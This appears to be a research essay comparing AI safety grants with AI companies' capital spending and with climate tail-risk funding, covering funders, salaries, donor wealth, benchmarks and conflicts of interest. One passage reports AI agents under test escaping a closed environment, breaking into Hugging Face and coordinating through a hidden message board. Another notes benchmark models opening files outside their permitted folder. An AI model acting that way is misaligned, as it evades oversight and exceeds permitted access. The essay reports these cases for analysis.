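| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
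| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, Amazon put $51 billion of its $79 billion into its cloud division. If that split holds all year, about $77 billion of the total lies outside cloud computing. But the total also omits researchers' pay and electricity, which are not capital spending, and investment by other companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, and reaches $828 billion. Depending on these choices, the ratio varies only from about 0.22 to 0.28 percent.

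The investment firm Vanguard puts capital spending by its own group of large cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. On those figures, AI safety grants rose from about 0.13 percent of that spending in 2025 to about 0.23 percent in 2026.

### What grantmakers give to AI safety

The $1.8 billion is the sum of eleven grantmakers' plans. Several entries are estimates from partial information, and a few of the smaller funds receive money from the larger ones.

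| Grantmaker | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351–400 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funds | about $30 million | about $50 million |
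| Total | $500–550 million | about $1.8 billion |

The largest entry is fairly reliable. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and commitments of $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals cover technical safety research, security and training new people. The higher figure of $400 million for 2025 probably also includes policy grants.

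Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and its $350 million assumes that the pace of the first half of 2026 continues. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large entries. The foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but it gave away only about $41 million that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Taylor promises at least $1 billion over a year in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, but that covers all of the foundation's work, including research on Alzheimer's disease. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the part of the foundation that deals with AI's dangers, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that his team is completing more than $130 million in grants. Those grants also cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.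 If only a quarter of the $250 million went to the safety of AI models, the total for all eleven grantmakers would fall by about a tenth.

Like Climate Policy Initiative's figures, the 2026 total of $1.8 billion counts commitments, some of which will take years to spend. For example, Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their users. Actual spending on AI safety in 2026 is therefore probably well below the total.

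### Company staff and public institutes

AI companies also employ safety researchers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and compares the investment in them to a rounding error. But Zaremba writes that the companies put substantial resources into model safety. Both could be right. If 300 people cost $1 million each, an invented figure, in pay and computing, the companies would be spending $300 million, which would be a lot for a research field but only 0.04 percent of what the four companies invest. The computing could cost far more, because testing a large model means running it many times.

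The American and British governments have their own AI safety institutes. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says they have struggled to keep staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). If so, even an accurate budget for the institutes would overstate what they can do. The table assumes that they spend $200 million a year between them, a figure that is also invented.

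OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to help essential services in the United States defend against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The last row includes the full amount under 2026.

| What counts as spending on AI safety | Amount | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving alone | $1.0 billion | 0.14% |
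| All eleven grantmakers | $1.8 billion | 0.25% |
| The same, plus $500 million for company staff and public institutes (invented) | $2.3 billion | 0.32% |
| The same, plus OpenAI's cyberdefence money | $3.3 billion | 0.45% |

Estimates of AI safety spending vary mainly because people disagree about whether to include company staff, cybersecurity, biosecurity and policy, and because money passed from one funder to another can be counted twice.

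### Investment that builds the hazard

Most climate finance makes the climate problem smaller, as when a wind farm displaces coal. A new data centre lets a company train and run more powerful AI, so the closer parallel to AI investment is investment in fossil fuels. The IEA forecast world energy investment of $3.3 trillion in 2025, with $2.2 trillion for clean energy and $1.1 trillion for fossil fuels, or about two dollars for clean energy for every dollar for fossil fuels. Grantmakers give a quarter of a cent to AI safety for every dollar the four technology companies invest.

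The argument that mainstream spending already reduces tail risk is weaker for AI than for climate. One percent of mitigation finance is about 250 times the $75 million spent on climate tail work, while 1 percent of the AI companies' investment is $7.3 billion, about four times the safety grants. Even 1 percent is a generous estimate of safety's share of that investment, since most of the money goes to chips and buildings.

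More spending on mitigation makes climate tail risks less important, while more investment in AI may make AI safety more important or leave less time to work on it.

If grantmakers carry out their plans, safety grants will have slightly more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the investment Vanguard counts has grown 1.9-fold. If returns are logarithmic and the danger grew in step with investment, an extra dollar for safety would now be worth a little under 60 percent of what it was worth in 2025. If the danger didn't grow at all, it would be worth about 30 percent. Either way, AI safety has become less neglected, though the large investment figures can obscure this. Nobody knows how closely the danger follows investment, because much of the new equipment serves ordinary customers and a better training method could matter more than another $10 billion of chips.

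The AI ratio is in one respect better evidence about priorities than the climate ratio, because Alphabet's managers decide how much to spend on both chips and safety researchers, while no one allocates the world's climate finance as a whole. But chips cost far more than salaries, so the fairest test of a company's priorities would be safety's share of its research staff and research computing.

### Whether an AI catastrophe is a tail risk

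Most people who study climate change expect gradual damage and argue about how much probability lies in the tail. People who study AI risk disagree about whether catastrophe is a tail risk at all. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10, which is too high to be a tail risk in the ordinary sense. Others think the danger is remote, similar to the climate tail or smaller.

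The size of this disagreement matters far more than the details of the budgets. AI safety grants are about 24 times the $75 million for the two kinds of climate tail work. The table is based on the assumptions that returns are logarithmic in both fields and that the two problems are equally hard to solve. It uses Ord's figure for climate and a range of figures for AI.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI | Compared with the climate's 1 in 1,000 | Value of an extra AI safety dollar, where an extra climate tail dollar = 1 |
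|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 times as likely | about 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 times as likely | about 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Equally likely | about 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | A tenth as likely | about 0.004 |

Someone who accepts Ord's numbers should prefer AI safety even though it already gets much more money, while someone who thinks the two risks are equally likely should prefer climate tail work by a wide margin. The values in the last column vary a thousandfold from top to bottom, whereas the budget varies only about threefold depending on what counts as safety spending.

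The calculation is crude. It leaves out uncounted work on climate tail risks, and mitigation that also lowers the climate risk. It also considers only existential catastrophe. Under Kemp and colleagues' lower threshold, the loss of a quarter of humanity, climate would probably compare better.

### How much product safety already covers

Companies have commercial reasons to make AI safe, so some work on catastrophic risk may happen without grants. Customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or leaks their data, and research that fixes those faults may also make more powerful systems easier to control. On this view, counting only AI safety grants misses a lot of indirect effort, as in the ageing example from 80,000 Hours.

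If ordinary product work achieved as much as another $5.4 billion of dedicated safety research, an extra dollar of grants would be worth only a quarter of what we would estimate based on the $1.8 billion figure. The $5.4 billion is invented, and the overlap between product work and safety research is probably much smaller for some dangers than for others.

Zaremba compares AI with electricity. After Thomas Edison's power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and killed workers and bystanders. Over the next decades, engineers and officials introduced insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code. The comparison favours product safety if AI accidents also start small and people have time to learn from them. But Zaremba warns that AI is developing far faster than electricity did, and he wants independent institutions,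 not just companies, to evaluate its safety.

A company also has too little at stake in the worst outcomes. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. If a company of that size caused $150 trillion of harm, its shareholders could lose no more than 1 percent of that. They would have good reason to prevent failures that drive away customers, but much less reason to spend as much on preventing a catastrophe as the potential harm would justify.

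An incident in July 2026 supports both sides. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI brought researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, onto its premises for six days. The company evidently had its own reasons to find out what went wrong, which fits the product-safety view. But its ordinary precautions had failed, and for part of the investigation it relied on Redwood, which had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

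Product safety therefore seems most likely to cover dangers that show up early in everyday use. It gives less reassurance about a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, because customers wouldn't notice the problem until it was too late for their complaints to help.

### Fewer agreed measures

Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in parts per million and warming in degrees, so they can check whether money has reduced the danger. Hausfather and colleagues, for example, credited policy and technology with lowering expected warming by about 0.7 °C. AI researchers can measure how well a model writes code or how much computing went into training it, but they have no agreed measure of the chance that it escapes human control. Donors therefore can't tell whether the $1.8 billion has reduced the danger, or whether the right amount would be ten times as much.

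A small share of spending is weaker evidence of neglect when there is no common unit for comparing results. Climate funders can at least make rough comparisons of the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions. An AI safety funder choosing between, say, a study of deception and a new testing laboratory has no common measure of what each would achieve. Better measurement might therefore be one of the more useful things to fund. Coefficient Giving has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI's progress. Like the Atlantic arrays, this work could improve many later decisions, but it mostly tracks what AI can do, which is only part of the danger.

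So far, the evidence on what extra money would achieve is mostly funders' own judgment. Coefficient Giving says it is finding many good opportunities and treats its rising totals as a sign of that. Most of its all-time grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, were made in 2026. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. This pattern could mean that the field has many unfunded opportunities, or that the funder is hurrying because it thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away. Coefficient Giving says it still rejects many good proposals, and outsiders have no equivalent of a carbon measurement to check its choices.

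People may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that its staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the funder closed one open call for proposals so that its staff could recruit people to fill gaps for which nobody suitable had applied. A donor's next dollar can therefore achieve little for a year or two even when a problem is neglected. The person who could help most might be an experienced engineer now working at an AI company.

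## Whether AI investment draws in or displaces work on catastrophic AI risk

Most climate finance doesn't compete with research on climate tail risks for money or staff. AI investment and AI safety are much more closely linked, because the companies that build the most powerful models also employ many of the researchers who study the dangers, own the computers those researchers need, and have made some of the field's likely donors very rich. AI investment could therefore help or harm safety work more than climate finance affects tail-risk research.

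### Donors who own AI shares

Only a small part of the recent growth in safety grants can clearly be traced to AI fortunes. Coefficient Giving, which accounts for more than half of the $1.8 billion expected in 2026, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The clearest case of AI wealth funding these grants is the OpenAI Foundation, whose $250 million would be about a fifth of the increase in the eleven grantmakers' total since 2025.

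Much more may come. The table values Anthropic's shares at $87.64, their price on 23 November 2026, a few days after trading began. The OpenAI figure is from the end of 2025.

| Source | Value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $167 billion | About 26 percent of the company, plus rights to more shares |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | about $118 billion | 80 percent of the seven founders' shares, not legally binding |
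| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | 5 percent of the company, with no timetable for giving it away |
| Anthropic employees' pledges, with the company's matching shares | about $70 billion | Many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes its title from Anthropic's description of the founders' pledges. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout, so the money may take years to reach a working charity. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe".

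Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimates that AI wealth will create about $370 billion of new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year and a twentieth of the spending, a hypothetical share, went to AI safety, AI safety funding would rise by nearly $2 billion a year, doubling the present total.

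The first gifts suggest even a twentieth could be optimistic. Anthropic has promised $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last gift, 9 percent of the $440 million total, has much to do with catastrophic risk, and it is political spending rather than research. These are the company's commitments, and its staff may give differently.

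The OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grants of $41 million understate its pace of giving. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, it approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million. The approved grants cover all its programmes and equal only 0.6 percent of the foundation's stake in OpenAI.

Expected AI wealth has already influenced Coefficient Giving, an older donor. In July, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response. If returns are logarithmic, this makes sense, because a dollar saved until 2028 will buy less if other donors are giving far more by then. So AI wealth may be drawing in other people's money before much of that wealth has arrived. A less committed donor could instead leave the field to the newcomers.

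### Money from governments and companies

Public alarm has also led governments to fund AI safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within about a year Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes. Publicly itemised funding since then includes about $159 million for the British institute, $36.5 million from Canada and nearly $20 million from Australia. Governments probably would not have spent this much so soon if the industry had stayed small.

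Governments can also change what they want from the work they fund. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names don't prove that the work changed, but both governments evidently wanted the public to think less about "safety".

AI companies support some outside research directly. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined with philanthropists to start a fund for independent safety research. The fund's total is tiny for companies of that size, at a little over $10 million according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The British institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, of which OpenAI provided £5.6 million, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*.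 The project gives 60 research teams in eight countries money, computing power and mentors.

The companies' own laboratories probably matter more. A search for papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, finds about 34 from 2020 and 657 from 2025, yet itemised grants for the subject total only about $1 million. Grant records omit a good deal of funding, including general support for organisations that do this work. Even so, companies and universities must have paid for much of the growth.

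### Salaries and computing power

The boom also makes it more expensive for nonprofits to employ safety researchers. When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google hires someone from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory run by Stella Biderman, that person's pay triples or quadruples, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. A hypothetical nonprofit with $10 million for salaries could employ 40 people at $250,000 each, but only 10 if it had to quadruple their pay. It may not have to match the companies' pay in full, because many people accept less money for work they believe in.

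A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a company may still work on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and the team's claim to that computing power ended. Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

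People move in other directions as well. Zaremba went from OpenAI to its foundation, and Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving for the same foundation to work on curing diseases. A few well-known cases don't show which way most researchers are going. New organisations are slightly better evidence. An incomplete count includes 24 that started work on AI safety in 2024 and 7 in 2025, so high salaries evidently haven't stopped people from leaving to found them.

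Universities have the weakest position in this competition. Philanthropists once gave hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research, mostly in university laboratories, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that corporate and venture money now far exceeds such gifts. An academic who can't afford to train a large model may join a company or choose questions that need less computing.

But the boom also produces the systems that safety researchers study. Researchers can't test whether an advanced AI system deceives its users until someone has built one. Shared equipment such as Argo floats also draws in climate research, but the floats don't increase the risks they are used to study.

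### Research that sells

Some safety research turns into a product, and the best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others published an early version in 2017, partly out of concern about controlling AI. It later became a standard way to make chatbots helpful. A search for papers on RLHF finds 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, almost three times as many as on mechanistic interpretability.

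The share of AI papers devoted to safety is very hard to interpret because it depends on whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counts as safety research. The field looks large and fast-growing if RLHF papers are included and much smaller if they are not, although some of the excluded papers surely help keep AI under control.

Subjects with less commercial appeal have done worse. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, has had few new projects since 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the field, turned to communications and policy in 2024. Commercial demand may have drawn attention away from the field, but researchers could also have sensibly concluded that it was of little use for understanding the large neural networks companies were building. The Paris targets and climate modelling raised the same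 problem, since a shift towards what funders want can also be a response to better information.

OpenAI's $1 billion pledge for cyberdefence looks more like part of a commercial agenda. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes it as subsidised access to the company's own security tools. The Straits Times reports that it also includes training and technical help. Hospitals and water companies may benefit a great deal, but access that OpenAI prices at $1 billion may cost it far less to provide, and some recipients will become paying customers. The pledge resembles the subsidised loans that Climate Policy Initiative counts at full value. Counting the full $1 billion as safety spending therefore overstates the total.

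### Whether safety tests measure safety

If models become safer simply by becoming more capable, AI investment already pays for safety, much as mitigation already lowers the chance of extreme warming. Researchers can check whether more capable models are safer by scoring them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with a general measure of ability, which combined results from many ordinary tests and explained about 70 percent of the variation between models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with this measure, so a company could improve them by building a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* argues that safety research should aim for improvements that ordinary development would not produce.

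Newer benchmarks tend to test how models behave when they can use tools, and their safety scores track ability much less closely. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of model quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), which tested six models on tasks devised by students, safety varied mainly because some models opened files outside the folder they were supposed to work in. Two of Anthropic's models scored 83 to 85 out of 100 on staying inside that folder, while a Gemini model scored about 32, a gap large enough to suggest that a developer's choices matter.

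*AcademiClaw* also concludes that safety does not reduce performance, because the correlation between the two was weak. This conclusion is too strong, because the paper seems to have measured the correlation across tasks within each model. Testing how safety training affects performance would require comparing the same model with and without the training.

A low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good, either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.690, better than five of the 21 models with valid results. The three benchmarks with the broadest coverage also ranked the same 18 models differently. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation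 of −0.64, but this pattern vanished across 18, which is a reason to be suspicious of findings from six models too.

These studies suggest that more capable models are not automatically safer. They don't show how much the companies' spending has improved safety, because the tests give conflicting results about which models are safe.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

Apart from crowding out, another worry is that safety grants could bring the danger closer by funding research that makes AI more commercially useful. RLHF, for example, made chatbots far more useful, which attracted customers and investors, and the investors paid for more powerful models. Some donors have also supported AI companies directly. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

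People who defend such work say companies would have found a way to make their models follow instructions anyway, because customers wanted it. Companies are also more likely to adopt a method that improves their products, and even a very safe technique protects people only if it is used. Researchers with access to the latest models can also find problems that outsiders would miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI would carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrived today, and that each year of preparation lowers that chance by 1 percentage point. A new safety method lowers the chance by another point but makes powerful AI arrive sooner. The method reduces the overall risk only if it brings the arrival forward by less than a year.

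| Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Preparation lost | Net change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 points | down 0.75 points |
| 1 year | 1 point | none |
| 2 years | 2 points | up 1 point |

It is unclear how to classify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If companies would have developed it a year later without help, its early supporters were responsible for only one year of its benefits and harms.

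Donors therefore have a reason to prefer work with little commercial value, since companies have less motive to do it and it is less likely to speed up AI development. Testing whether a model hides its intentions probably fits this description better than making the model more helpful. But such testing may have some commercial value too, because a company that can prove its model is trustworthy may sell it to more cautious customers.

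### Growing budgets and rising prices

Funding for climate tail work can grow while its share of climate spending falls. AI safety grants have recently grown faster than AI investment, but the comparison may be less favourable over a longer period. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021, which was a large increase for the field but very little compared with what companies were investing in AI by then.

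For climate, a falling share of spending on tail risks matters little if the amount is rising. This argument is weaker for AI, because the industry sets researchers' salaries and the price of chips. If a safety budget doubles while salaries triple, it pays for a third fewer people. A boom in wind farms doesn't raise oceanographers' wages in this way. The number of people working on AI safety, and the computing power they can use, would therefore be better measures of safety work than dollars.

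### When AI shares fall

The case of American ocean research shows that work on tail risks can suffer when the mainstream budget it relies on shrinks. AI safety funding could be similarly exposed to the stock market. The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were worth about $156 billion at Anthropic's share price early on its first day of trading, and $144 billion two trading days later. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes independent scrutiny of AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

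AI safety lost a large donor in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on his fortune, had given roughly $32 million to the field between February and August that year. After the collapse, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money.

A good reply to this worry is that if AI shares fall because the technology disappoints, the danger probably falls too, so safety work would have the most money in the futures where it is most needed. Cutting emissions has the same advantage, since it prevents the most warming when the climate is most sensitive. But shares can also fall because competition drives down prices, which would leave the models as powerful as before. The money may also come too late. Anthropic's founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares, and the AI Futures Project,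 which publishes forecasts of AI progress, expects that in 2027 there will be systems that can replace the best AI researchers.

Donors can protect grantees by selling shares early and moving the proceeds into other assets, or by paying several years of a grant in advance. Neither would help with money they haven't yet decided to give.

### Funders with a stake in the answer

Stardust's investors have a financial interest in solar geoengineering looking safe. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar interest in OpenAI, with far more money at stake. Even if no one told it to, the foundation might avoid research that could show a new model is too dangerous to sell.

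The foundation's published priorities are at least compatible with that concern. Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, and that the foundation now considers this only part of what is needed. Its other concerns, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, are serious, and a thoughtful funder with no shares could choose the same ones. But a grant for air filters or hospital computers is unlikely to produce evidence that OpenAI should delay a model.

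Funders can reduce this influence by letting others choose the projects. The AI Security Institute oversees selection for the Alignment Project, and OpenAI says its contribution won't affect the choices. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, who has spent much of his career on the risk of losing control of AI, was joining its board. He may push the foundation towards harder questions, but he can't decide its grants alone.

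The investigation of OpenAI's July incident shows why a second source of money is useful. Redwood Research, which took part, depends partly on Coefficient Giving, and Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. OpenAI could complain that Coefficient has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Berger denies that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". Even so, several funders with different interests are safer than one. More money alone wouldn't have given investigators access, however, because OpenAI decided who could examine its systems.
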